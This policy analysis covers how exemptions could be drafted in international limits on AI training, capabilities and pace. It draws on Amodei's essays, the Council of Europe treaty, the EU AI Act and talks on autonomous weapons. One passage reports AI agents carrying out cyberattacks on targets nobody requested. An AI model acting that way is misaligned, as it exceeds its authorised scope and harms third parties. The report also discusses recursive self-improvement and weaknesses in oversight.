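# Exemptions and carve-outs in international restrictions on AI capabilities

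## What an exemption is and where agreements on AI stand

An exemption, or carve-out, frees an activity, purpose or actor from a restriction that would otherwise apply to it. Treaties on weapons and chemicals commonly contain exemptions, and an international limit on AI would need them too. No treaty limiting the general capabilities of AI systems is in force, but company heads, researchers and policy institutes have proposed such limits. Their proposals differ at least as much in what they would allow as in what they would stop.

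Suppose forty hospitals pool their patient records, scans and genome sequences to train one large AI model that would help doctors recognise rare diseases and choose treatments. The model must also understand ordinary language, so the consortium adds textbooks, journals and a lot of general text. Its country has joined a treaty that forbids training runs above a fixed size, and the planned run is nearly twice that size. Almost none of the treaty's supporters wanted to stop hospitals. The consortium asks for an exemption to be drafted.

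A clause that says "medical AI is exempt" would also cover a company that signs up one hospital as a partner and then trains its next general-purpose model. A clause that exempts hospitals instead would depend on who owns the project, which has little bearing on what the finished model can do. If the clause covers only models that can do nothing but medicine, the consortium probably fails the test, because a model that has learned from that much text and biology will be able to do other things as well, possibly including some of the things with pathogens that worried the treaty's negotiators. After training, anyone who holds a copy of the model can also train it further for something else. The drafter therefore needs a feature of the project that justifies the exemption and that an inspector from a rival state can check, and the second requirement is usually harder to meet.

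### What an agreement can restrict

An agreement on AI can restrict uses, capabilities, training computation or the pace of progress. How much hospitals need an exemption depends on which of these it restricts.

A restriction on uses forbids certain uses of AI, whichever system is used. Under a ban on making biological weapons with AI, the consortium can train any system without permission. The drawback is that the rule applies only when someone uses a system. By then, systems able to help with the forbidden use may be widespread, and the parties rely on nobody using them that way.

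A capability-based restriction applies before anyone uses the system. It forbids building or holding a system that can do certain things, such as guide an untrained person through making a dangerous virus, even if the owner never intends to use it that way. This may cause problems for hospitals because much medical knowledge is dual use, meaning that it can serve both harmless and harmful ends. A model that can explain why one strain of a virus spreads faster than another could help a vaccine designer, but also someone who wants to cause harm. The restriction is also hard to follow in practice because people find out what a model can do largely by testing it after it has been built.

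Limits on training computation, or compute thresholds, avoid that problem by counting something the developer can calculate beforehand. Training consists of a very large number of arithmetic steps, which are counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. For language models, a common rule of thumb is that the total is six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of tokens (the fragments of text or image it learns from). Two of the six operations are for processing each token, and four are for working out how to correct the parameters afterwards. If the hospitals plan to train a model with 100 billion parameters on 3 trillion tokens, the run needs 6 × 10¹¹ × 3 × 10¹², or 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. It would be prohibited under a treaty that capped training at 10²⁴ FLOP, a figure chosen only for this example.

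A cap on training computation counts operations in the same way whether a model is meant for cancer research or cyberattacks. This makes a cap comparatively easy to check, but it also means a cap needs a longer list of exemptions than the other kinds of limit. A draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, is built around such a cap. Caps also miss some capable models. The consortium could take an existing model of the same size and give it post-training (further training to specialise it) on 50 billion tokens of patient data. By the same rule of thumb, this takes 3 × 10²² FLOP, three per cent of the cap, and the result might serve doctors just as well. The treaty's drafters have to decide whether to add the computation that went into the original model, and they could easily overlook this.

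Restrictions on pace are the newest of the four ideas and the least worked out. They limit how fast the best systems improve, so they mainly concern frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest capability yet reached. Some versions more specifically target AI research automation, the use of AI to do the research and engineering that produces better AI. A hospital model would normally fall outside both kinds of limit, unless the consortium lets AI agents design it and they come up with a training method that works for any model. Pace limits also don't cover narrow AI, meaning systems for one kind of task, such as predicting the shapes of proteins or driving a car. The consortium's model is hard to classify because it has one purpose but can read, write and reason about most of what its training text contains. A drafter who exempts "narrow AI" will have to decide whether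 purpose or ability makes a system narrow.

### The forms an exemption can take

When a restriction does cover the hospitals, there are six ways to exempt them. The table gives a possible clause for each and the fact that would determine whether the clause applies.

| Form | How the clause might read | What an inspector would have to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Scope exclusion | "This agreement does not apply to health care." | Only that the project is health care, and possibly not even that, since the agreement gives inspectors no rights there |
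| Purpose test | "Training above the cap is lawful for medical purposes." | Why the consortium is training the model, and what it does with it later |
| Listed exception | "The cap does not apply to models that read medical scans or predict drug interactions." | Whether this model fits the description |
| Licensed exception | "The authority may permit a run above the cap, on conditions." | Whether the consortium keeps the conditions |
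| Exempt actor | "The cap does not apply to accredited public hospitals." | Who really controls the computers and the finished model |
| Time-limited exemption | "Hospitals may exceed the cap until the end of 2028." | The date, and whether training stops then |

Drafters can combine these types of exemption, and usually should. For example, a licence can specify a purpose, apply to one actor and expire after two years. Drafters can also add a sunset clause, which ends an exemption on a set date unless the parties renew it, to any of the others.

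Purpose tests and scope exclusions look alike on paper but work very differently. If the treaty applies to hospitals but permits training runs for medical purposes, the consortium still has duties under it, which may include declaring the run, keeping records and admitting inspectors. If the treaty excludes health care altogether, neither the cap nor those duties apply. A state that wants to keep something secret will therefore ask for a scope exclusion, even where a purpose test would allow the same work.

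The United States already grants licensed exceptions to its export controls on advanced AI chips for China. According to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (Reuters, carried by AsiaOne, 2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, was still the most advanced one Chinese buyers could get with a licence. He also said that Chinese firms had ordered few of them because China is trying to build its own supply. Governments that hope to trade exemptions for restraint therefore risk offering exceptions that the other side hardly uses. Because these licences are US policy, Washington can also tighten them alone. That same week, it took further steps to restrict Chinese access to chips, including those in overseas data centres that Chinese customers rent.

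### Amodei's four levels of agreement

The most widely discussed ranking of possible international agreements on AI comes from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and would be bound by any of these agreements. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published on 12 September 2026, Amodei (2026) argued that the industry should slow down for two reasons. First, AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was doing more of the work of building its successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. Second, in an incident involving OpenAI and the company Hugging Face, a swarm of AI agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei thought that even one or two extra years could greatly reduce the danger if developers spent them on making models safer.

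The essay sets out a three-step plan. Each leading company would first give outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with government help where the law is an obstacle. Finally, the United States and other democracies would seek agreement with authoritarian governments. Amodei distinguished four levels of ambition for this last step. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, an Associated Press report (Huamani and Chan, 2026), lists them from most to least feasible.

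The most feasible agreement is a ban on "certain narrow and obviously dangerous uses of AI", such as producing biological weapons or allowing users to produce them. It would leave unrestricted all training runs, nearly all capabilities, the speed of progress and any military use that the parties do not list. It would barely affect the hospitals. But the ban on allowing users to produce weapons matters, because it covers the company whose model helped as well as the person who made the weapon. Vaccine laboratories ask a model some of the same questions as a weapon-maker would. Refusing all such questions would block legitimate research, but a company that answers them will want a clause that protects it.

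At the next level up, governments would agree to test models before release for risks in areas like cybersecurity and biology, perhaps through a global standards body. Testing would not restrict training, and a failed test would have no consequences unless the parties added a rule specifying them. The larger gap is that testing would be required only before release, so a company could use an untested model internally for months, including to build the next model. The hospitals could use the same gap if they kept their model on their own wards, and so could a defence ministry, which does not want to release anything.

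Amodei considers a "speed limit" on self-improvement even harder. It would apply to models that can develop improved versions of themselves on their own, but not to the size of training runs, the sale and use of existing models, or progress that comes from human researchers. He argued that a state which slows from extremely fast to merely fast "gives up relatively little strategic advantage", and compared the idea to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles and left each side its deterrent. The comparison works for the motive but less well for verification, since missiles are objects of a known kind and self-improvement has no obvious unit. The limit's scope also depends heavily on what "on their own" means. If one engineer approves each change that an AI system proposes, a company could maintain that its models are not improving themselves, and a loosely worded limit would then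 exempt most of what it was meant to slow.

The hardest level is a "full pacing, or even 'pause'", under which the participating governments would substantially limit the overall rate of AI development. Pacing and a pause are rather different agreements. Amodei's essay defines pacing as letting training continue while companies take the time they need to make their models safe and outside evaluators confirm that they have done so. A pause would presumably stop frontier training for a while but let people keep using existing models. The hospitals would want to know which of the two their government had signed, and whether it covered all AI development or only frontier development.

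The burden of proof shifts with each level. If an agreement bans only a short list of uses, an accuser has to show that someone broke the ban, whereas under a general limit, hospitals and anyone else who wants an exemption have to show that they deserve it. The two kinds of agreement might permit much the same activities, but a general limit needs an authority to hear requests for exemptions, and it gives every company and ministry a reason to describe its work as medical.

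Huamani and Chan also collected objections. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute called the coordination that a slowdown needs "highly unrealistic" at present, which counts heavily against the two upper levels and less against the lowest. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution said that regulation would have less force without scientifically valid ways to test models, and the second level consists almost entirely of such tests. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected to an exemption in Amodei's plan, under which the US government would give leading companies a waiver from antitrust law so that they could agree on a pace. Gomez said that a handful of companies from one country would then be setting the limits for everyone. He leads a competitor and has an interest in saying so, but his point stands, because those who draft a restriction also choose who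 will have to ask for exemptions.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, ruled out one end of his own earlier scale by calling stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not get there first and that the benefits are large. The essay proposes five principles for legislation. Companies would have to assess the risks of their models, let others test and audit them, and take in embedded evaluators. The law would also pace the frontier as a whole and set speed limits "to prevent full recursive self-improvement". The word "full" creates a carve-out, since partial self-improvement would remain lawful. Amodei noted that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence had advocated steps similar to embedded evaluators across the industry. He also wants the United States to keep its restrictions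 on chip exports while it talks to China, so he is asking Beijing to accept limits on its AI work without any relief from the limits on its hardware.

### What exists in December 2026

Two months before Amodei's first essay, employees of the leading AI companies had asked for something more modest than any of the four levels. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement with 1,171 signatories at the time, asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories include Amodei himself and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, but they wanted the option, because each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone and the technical and legal means to do it together do not exist. The request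 concerns only automated AI development at the frontier, and on a plain reading it would not affect hospitals or most other users and makers of AI.

The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other of accidents, but not to limit training, capabilities or pace. The arrangement dates from Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026. According to the White House fact sheet, as summarised by Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, the two countries would call the technology "super intelligence", the term President Trump prefers, hold a regular dialogue on its risks and benefits with the next meeting by November, and open a communication channel for AI incidents. Drafters who borrow the official wording should bear in mind that it covers AI of any kind, whereas superintelligence usually means AI that far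 exceeds human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that both governments confirmed the channel and describes the summit as one without major breakthroughs.

The result is less than a signed treaty on AI, though Berkowitz called it a pact and looser accounts have made it sound like a treaty. Berkowitz also pointed out that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel and what either side would have to report. Until this is settled, the gap will work as an exemption, because each government can decide for itself that an embarrassing accident in a military laboratory is not an "incident". The channel still seems to have been in preparation in November. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, reports that Bessent told an American audience the two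 countries were establishing it. It is not clear whether the dialogue held its November meeting.

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit, and the two governments gave different accounts of the result. According to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), Xi said that the countries should coordinate against the security risks of AI and ensure that it always remains under human control, and Trump called for more cooperation on farm products, energy and super intelligence. Xinhua reported no signed document on AI and no agreement about its military use. A day later, Bessent told the American broadcaster CNBC that the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. Neither account mentions a limit on building more capable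 systems, and *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Trump used the summit to oppose global rules that might constrain AI. AI chips and export controls were among the large disputes that remained, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026).

If Bessent's version is right, the military understanding is a restriction on use, similar to the lowest of Amodei's levels, and it already has a carve-out. AsiaOne quotes him as saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions", but he ended the same sentence by ruling out autonomy in "major military actions", and shortly afterwards he spoke only of a "major military operation". The first wording would bar a drone from choosing its own target, but the other two would allow it in a small enough engagement. Bessent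 did not define "major" in the remarks that Reuters reported. The presidents are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

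## Working out what governments will ask to keep

Governments rarely announce what they would refuse to give up in a future treaty, so the best guide to what they will ask for is the exclusions they have already written into several texts on AI. Officials like to reuse wording that their lawyers have accepted, and a ministry that is exempt from one set of rules will expect the same exemption in later ones.

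Drafters can expect the same demands they see in these texts, but much harder bargaining over them. Most of the texts protect people's rights or regulate products, so an exclusion does the other parties little harm. If France keeps its intelligence services out of a law on product safety, Germany is no worse off. If France kept them out of a limit on training frontier models, Germany and everyone else would have to worry about what those services were building.

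### What governments have already excluded

In September 2024 the Council of Europe, a 46-state human rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened the first binding treaty on AI for signature. Its parties promise to keep activities involving AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Article 3 sets the limits of that promise (Council of Europe, 2024).

Under the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, a party "shall not be required to apply this Convention" to AI activities that protect its national security interests. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls this a blanket exemption, which is slightly too strong because a party may still choose to apply the treaty to those activities. According to the Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2024), the exemption covers security work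 by any type of entity, so it applies to private contractors as well as the agencies that hire them. The proposal for the EU to join the treaty (carried by EU Monitor) explains that exempt activities must still respect international human rights law and democratic institutions. But those obligations bind the parties anyway, and the treaty's own oversight does not cover exempt activities.

The defence clause has no conditions: "Matters relating to national defence do not fall within the scope of this Convention." No government had to argue for it, because the organisation's founding Statute of 1949 already excluded defence from its work. The research clause excludes work on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with people's rights. The forty hospitals could therefore train their model outside the treaty, but would come under it once they ran tests that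 might harm patients. This exemption is sensible in a human rights treaty, but it would defeat a limit on training, because training always comes before a system is available for use.

The fiercest argument was over whether the treaty should cover private companies. In January 2024 the United States, Canada, Israel, Japan and the United Kingdom threatened not to sign if it did, according to Akin Gump's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* (2024). They wanted the treaty to cover companies only in states that opted in. Under the final compromise, every party must address the risks from private AI, but it can declare that it will do so through "other appropriate measures" instead of the treaty's own obligations. The Loop's *What the Council of Europe's new treaty tells us* attributes this option to American advocacy. The five governments won this concession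 by threatening not to sign, and all of them later signed.

Campaigners had anticipated both exclusions. ARTICLE 19's *Open letter to Council of Europe AI Convention negotiators* asked for equal treatment of public and private bodies and no blanket exemption for security, though it did not name a government as the security clause's sponsor. CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty* records that the Council of Europe's own parliamentary assembly regretted the unequal treatment of public and private bodies. In Computer Weekly's *UK and others sign first 'binding' treaty on AI and human rights*, the analyst Nick Reiners said that because of the security carve-out, the treaty would not affect Israel's use of AI to select targets in Gaza.

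The EU's AI Act, also from 2024, is a law for companies that sell or use AI in the European market. Article 2(3) excludes systems placed on the market, put into service or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The European Commission's first draft, in 2021, excluded only military systems. The member states' governments, with France among the most insistent, added defence and national security in 2022, and the European Parliament conceded in the final talks. The addition exempted intelligence services and their suppliers from a law that would otherwise have classed some of their tools as high-risk.

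The word "exclusively" narrows the article's military exemption. According to the Act's recitals, a system with both a military and a civilian purpose must comply, and so must a military system later put to civilian use. The Act also excludes systems developed solely for scientific research, which the governments wanted, and development work before a product reaches the market, which the Parliament wanted as well, but it still covers tests in real-world conditions.

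Despite their rivalry, the United States and China both left military AI out of the resolutions they sponsored at the United Nations. In March 2024 the General Assembly adopted a US resolution on safe and trustworthy AI, and in July it adopted a Chinese one on helping poorer countries build AI capacity. Both passed without a vote, and both cover only AI "in the non-military domain". The Assembly put the same limit on the scientific panel and the global dialogue on AI that it created in 2025. A December 2024 resolution from the Netherlands and South Korea addressed military AI, but it requested only views and a report and imposed no duties.

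Together, these exclusions leave a gap in the regulation of military AI. The EU Act's recitals justify its military exclusion partly on the ground that public international law is a better place to regulate lethal force. But the Council of Europe's treaty, which is part of public international law, also excludes defence, as do the General Assembly's main texts on AI. Binding rules could still come from the UN talks on conventional weapons, but governments there have been unable to agree even to negotiate them.

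### Weapons, cyber operations, intelligence and surveillance

The 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than ten years, and their talks give the fullest record of what defence ministries want. The parties decide by consensus, so a single government can block a new rule. The Japan Times (2021) reported that the United States, Japan and others blocked one that year.

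A group of government experts then spent 2024 to 2026 on a text without deciding whether it would be binding. The December 2025 draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), defined a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. It left open the possibility of excluding "certain types of systems" later. States were to refrain from making or acquiring weapons that could never comply with the laws of war, but could keep a few "solely for the purposes of training and the development of countermeasures", and had to destroy them afterwards.

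Under an AI treaty, a defence ministry will probably make the same request, asking for a forbidden model to learn how to defend against it. The analogy is poor because the draft allowed only the "minimum quantity necessary", a limit that is meaningful for drones in a warehouse but means very little for a file that anyone with access can copy.

Existing defensive weapons were a particular problem. Many warships carry guns, such as the American Phalanx, that can shoot down incoming missiles without waiting for a person, who would react too slowly. In the Government of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, a statement to other delegations, the group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, said that whether the definition should include such systems was controversial. By September 2026, according to an automatic United Nations transcript, he had put on record that the definition depends on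 what a system "is capable of", not on its purpose or primary function, and that the group had considered proposals based on purpose and not adopted them. A weapon may apparently still fall outside the definition if the people planning the attack have picked out the specific group of targets, such as a particular formation, but not if they name only a class of targets and let the machine select within it.

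This is an encouraging precedent for anyone drafting AI exemptions. The most natural military request is a purpose test ("defensive systems are exempt"), and a group that included the United States and Russia did without one. They gave up little by doing so, though, because the text isn't binding, and governments will probably ask for such a test again. The January 2023 version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires senior officials to review these weapons before development and again before use, but it exempts supervised systems that protect crewed ships and bases from sudden or massed attacks.

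The group gave up some provisions to reach consensus. Delegations discussed the finished text a week later, in a meeting recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, another automatic transcript. Brazil complained that the group had removed references to reliability, predictability and traceability, and had failed to recognise the ban on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate or limit. The December draft had contained that ban. Austria blamed a few delegations that had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute.

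Individual governments made fairly clear in their statements what they wanted to protect. Russia saw no convincing argument for any additional restrictions and wanted each state to decide for itself how humans control its weapons. India asked that rules not impede "legitimate research, development and peaceful use". Turkey recorded its understanding that the text does not affect research or industry, permits autonomous self-protection and navigation within limits that a human has authorised, and never requires a state to share source code or training data. In a treaty on AI, Turkey's last point would work as an exemption from inspection, even if all the treaty's written limits applied to every state.

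The United States objected mainly to the term "human control". At the March session, its delegation refused the term and proposed "good faith human judgement and care", according to Laura Varella of the disarmament programme Reaching Critical Will (Varella 2026, *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*). The United States later praised the September text, which contains the phrase "control and human judgment", so its position on wording had shifted somewhat in six months. Turkey, however, insisted that the September wording creates no new legal standard.

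The review conference in November 2026 then had to decide what to do with the text. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that opposition from the United States, Russia and other military powers prevented a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, although campaigners counted 98 states that supported one or were open to it. The experts got two more years, 2027 and 2028, to work out an instrument, and governments will decide only afterwards whether it will be binding. The Geneva-based group Lex International had also named India and Israel among the main opponents of negotiations, according to The Express Tribune (2026). So far, the governments with the most to exempt have found it easier to block negotiations on a binding treaty than to ask for an exemption.

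States have written down much less about cyber operations, and what they have written leaves them free to act. The Pentagon directive does not apply to autonomous cyber capabilities. The Council of Europe's 2001 cybercrime convention makes it an offence to enter a computer "without right", but its explanatory report exempts what governments do under lawful authority. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026 proposes controls and audits against cyber risks, but *The AI accord leaves weapons out* (Mahmood, 2026) points out that the accord does not regulate AI agents capable of launching sophisticated attacks and does not legally bind its signatories.

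Requests to exempt cyber defence will be the hardest to refuse. A model does the same work to find an unknown flaw in a power grid's software whether the operator then repairs the flaw or an enemy exploits it. If the treaty exempted defensive use, inspectors would have to find out what a government did with its list of flaws, and few governments would show that list to anyone. Drafters will find it easier to exempt a named activity, such as testing a country's own networks under the operator's supervision, than to exempt "cyber defence".

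Intelligence agencies need an exemption mainly to protect secrecy. A general-purpose model can translate intercepted calls or summarise ten thousand reports, and a cap on training or a limit on pace would not stop an agency from using a model it already has. But the agency cannot accept an inspector seeing its questions and data. Governments will probably ask to exclude national security from the scope of the restrictions, as in both European texts, although a rule protecting the contents of the computers would meet most of the need. The size of a training run and the identity of whoever ordered it are much less sensitive than the intercepts, though some agencies would want to hide those details too.

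Governments also keep domestic surveillance when they write bans, even though no foreign army gives them a reason to. The AI Act prohibits police from using real-time facial recognition in public places, except to find certain victims and missing people, prevent a terrorist attack or another imminent threat to life, or locate suspects in listed serious crimes. Police generally need prior approval from a judge or an independent authority for these uses. The Act does not apply to an intelligence service that uses the same cameras exclusively for national security, because Article 2 excludes that use. States have thus asked for a licensed exception for the police and a scope exclusion for the security services. If a drafter grants both, the boundary between them will matter more than the ban.

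A dispute in early 2026 shows how strongly one government wanted to keep these uses available. Anthropic's terms prohibited mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and when the company would not change them, the US government designated it a "supply chain risk", as Varella recounts. OpenAI announced an agreement with the military a few hours later. According to the reported wording, OpenAI's system will not independently direct autonomous weapons where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The restriction does not apply where none of these requires human control, and the department can widen that exemption by changing its own policy.

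### Why both powers could accept a limit on nuclear use

In November 2024, in Lima, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on a limit on military AI. The White House reported that both leaders affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The commitment is not legally binding, and it covers only that decision, so AI may still watch for incoming missiles, propose targets, and brief a president who has minutes to decide.

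Charlie Andrade, a student at the University of Kansas, attributes the agreement to a shared risk in China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026). Neither government benefits if an AI system on either side decides to launch a nuclear weapon, whereas their demands conflicted in trade disputes. This is plausible, but shared risk cannot be the whole reason, because both countries also risk an accident with an autonomous drone swarm or a cyber weapon that spreads too far, and they have agreed on nothing comparable there.

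How little the limit required of either side probably explains more. The United States had already committed itself to keeping a human in the loop for nuclear decisions in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, and no leader is eager to hand the decision to a machine. Neither side had to cancel a programme, admit an inspector or give up an advantage. The limit also applies equally to both, whatever the size of their arsenals or the quality of their models. A limit on autonomous drones would meet few of these conditions, since both armies want the drones and the side with the better AI wins. Bessent's formula for military decisions similarly requires little of either side because it leaves "major" undefined.

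Andrade would add three limits to the nuclear agreement: no AI that improves itself without human approval, no help with weapons of mass destruction, and no autonomous cyberattacks. The ban on help with weapons comes closest to the Lima pattern, because neither government gains much from a model that helps strangers make a virus. The leading country would give up much more by accepting the limit on self-improvement.

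### What the United States, China and poorer states want

President Trump's executive order of January 2025 made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". In September 2025 his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that the United States would "totally reject all efforts by international bodies" to assert centralised control over AI. On this view, its lead keeps the country safe, and a global regulator would mostly slow those who are ahead. The dialogue with China a year later did not replace this position, and in Shenzhen Trump was still opposing global rules.

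Mahmood writes that American laboratories are, by some estimates, six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, and that some US policymakers want to extend this lead to as much as two years before they negotiate. These policymakers expect that closing loopholes in export controls would persuade Beijing to accept a deal before its position got worse. The official documents do not set out this plan, but they are consistent with it. A government that follows it will ask to keep its chip controls, its military work and probably any training that maintains its lead.

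China's official statements emphasise the right to development. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 says all countries, whatever their size, strength or social system, should have "equal rights to develop and use AI". It opposes technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures", which in practice means American export controls. It also calls for states, especially major powers, to be prudent with military AI, but does not propose that they give any up. In the weapons talks, China's 2018 position paper listed several features of the systems of concern, including that no one can stop them once they have started and that they learn beyond human expectations. Hardly any military would want such a weapon, so a ban using that definition would not affect China's actual programmes.

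A fixed cap on training stops the leading country at the cap but lets a country that is behind catch up, provided it can get the chips, whereas a limit that lets every country improve at the same rate keeps that country behind for as long as the treaty lasts. China is therefore likely to ask for a catch-up exemption from any limit on pace and for access to hardware under any cap. The United States has the opposite interest in both cases. China may think that a treaty the United States presents as a modest restraint on both sides would make the American lead permanent.

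Mahmood thinks history supports the Chinese suspicion. He argues that two powers have reached strategic arms agreements either at rough parity or when one side concluded it could not win and was better off locking in its disadvantage. SALT II, START and New START set equal ceilings for both sides. A two-year lead would fit the second case if China gave up hope of closing it, but Beijing's drive for its own chips suggests it has not given up.

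Poorer states mostly ask instead for help in developing AI. The General Assembly resolution of July 2024 on capacity-building, which more than 140 states co-sponsored, calls for help to developing countries and an open, non-discriminatory business environment for AI. The African Union's AI strategy of the same year focuses on skills, data and computing infrastructure. In the September talks on autonomous weapons, the Philippines also demanded that the great military powers not treat the subject as mainly theirs to discuss.

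An exemption for small training runs would give these countries little, because few of them plan to train anything near a frontier cap. They need chips, affordable access to good models and people who can adapt them, and an exemption from a restriction doesn't oblige anyone to supply these. Getting these countries to sign a treaty will require an obligation to share as well as a list of exceptions, and the companies and governments that hold the models will want exceptions to that obligation.

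### Should the military be exempt?

The case for exempting the military is that no state will sign otherwise. Governments excluded defence or security from both European texts, the states with the most advanced armies blocked a negotiating mandate in Geneva, and the United States punished a company for a much smaller refusal. Singapore said in September that a binding treaty would "hardly be considered effective" if the states that can build and operate autonomous weapons stay outside it. A limit that covers the civilian laboratories of every major power might be worth having even if it leaves out their armies.

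But this argument draws on a skewed sample. The European texts are about rights and products, and their parties were not seeking military restraint from each other. When states have negotiated about weapons, they have bound their armed forces, sometimes completely, as in the conventions on biological and chemical weapons. The nuclear non-proliferation treaty lets states without nuclear weapons use nuclear material in naval reactors, but this is a narrow exception and does not exempt the military as a whole. States accepted such limits because they expected their rivals to be bound too. These cases support a weaker claim, that no state will bind its military unless it believes the other side's military is bound as well. It is unclear how far inspectors can provide that assurance for AI, and the less they can, the more likely a military exemption becomes.

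The first objection to exempting "military AI" is how much the exemption would cover. Armed forces and intelligence agencies are the most likely buyers of AI that plans attacks, breaks into networks or acts without waiting for approval, and because they work in secret, fewer outsiders would notice if it went wrong. They also use the same general-purpose models as everyone else. Varella writes that the US military used Claude in its war on Iran even after the dispute with Anthropic. Once a ministry became a customer, the exemption would therefore cover much of what a civilian limit was supposed to restrict.

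Civilian developers would then have a reason to seek military sponsorship. Suppose the hospitals' training run exceeds the treaty's cap and the army medical corps offers to sponsor it. The run would become legal, even though the patients, the data and the finished model would stay the same. A company with a general-purpose model has far more money at stake and could make the same arrangement with a defence ministry. Some developers would refuse, since military sponsorship brings secrecy and conditions they may dislike. But when one company refused the Pentagon's terms in early 2026, a competitor took the contract within hours, which suggests that such refusals restrain the industry only a little.

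The EU AI Act exempts only systems used "exclusively" for military, defence or national security purposes. The same wording would help less in a treaty that limits training. The Act governs products, so it can apply to a military system when somebody brings it to the civilian market. A limit on training has to apply before the model exists. If a defence ministry has already trained a model, requiring the model to comply when it enters civilian use comes too late to prevent the training, and the ministry still has its copy.

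The case against exempting armed forces is stronger than the case for it where an agreement limits the amount or pace of AI training, and weaker where it bans particular uses. A treaty against helping people make biological weapons can exempt most military AI and lose little, provided that ban still applies to armies. A cap on training would limit little if it left armies out. Drafters of a cap could exempt what armed forces do with permitted models and let them keep the contents of their computers secret, but count every large training run towards the same limit, whoever pays for it. Armed forces would keep their targeting tools and intelligence intercepts, but they could not order a model that was forbidden to everyone else. Russia's and Turkey's statements in Geneva suggest that even this would meet resistance, and the United States would have to accept that its military could not use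 a larger training run to stay ahead.

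## Working out what companies will ask to keep, and what it is worth

Companies will ask to keep whatever earns them money now and whatever will keep them ahead of competitors later. Current earnings became easier to measure in October 2026, when Anthropic filed a prospectus (Form S-1) to sell shares to the public. Whatever will keep companies ahead is harder to price, because it is largely the AI that developers use themselves to build their next models, and no customer pays for that use.

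### What each capability earns

*Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, fourteen times as much as a year earlier. Second-quarter revenue was $11.6 billion, and computing costs were $5.6 billion. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives third-quarter revenue as $16.8 billion.

These totals don't separate one use of the models from another. The closest available breakdown is from February, when sales of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, passed a rate of $2.5 billion a year, according to Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* gives the whole company's rate at the time as $14 billion a year, so Claude Code made up about 18 per cent. The real share for coding was higher, because many programmers use Claude through other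 companies' tools, which pay Anthropic separately for access. The total rate had passed $47 billion by late May, so the February share may no longer hold.

Large customers are increasingly important to Anthropic. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue*, reports that over 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 in the year to September. Tully puts the number a year earlier at 950.

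| Capability | What public figures show | What its sellers will probably ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Coding and software agents | Claude Code above $2.5 billion a year in February 2026, about 18% of Anthropic's sales; all coding together earns more | Freedom to sell coding agents and keep improving them |
| Office and customer-service agents | Over 11,900 large Anthropic customers, with no split between office work and coding | No approval for each new use |
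| Consumer assistants | No audited figure from OpenAI, which has postponed its share sale and with it a prospectus | Freedom to release new models to the public |
| Drug discovery | No 2026 split. In January 2024 Alphabet's Isomorphic Labs agreed deals with Eli Lilly and Novartis worth $82.5 million up front and nearly $3 billion more if the work succeeds | An exemption for medical and biological models |
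| Robotics and driving | No split. Alphabet has reported its driverless-taxi company Waymo together with other ventures | An exemption for narrow AI |
| Developers' own use in research | No sales, since developers do not charge themselves; the gain is speed, and estimates of it vary widely | No limit on internal use, and no inspectors watching it |

Companies will probably cite medicine most often when they argue for exemptions, but they will probably be least willing to give up coding. Exempting systems that can only drive cars carries little risk and pleases voters, but it does almost nothing for a company that depends on selling general-purpose models.

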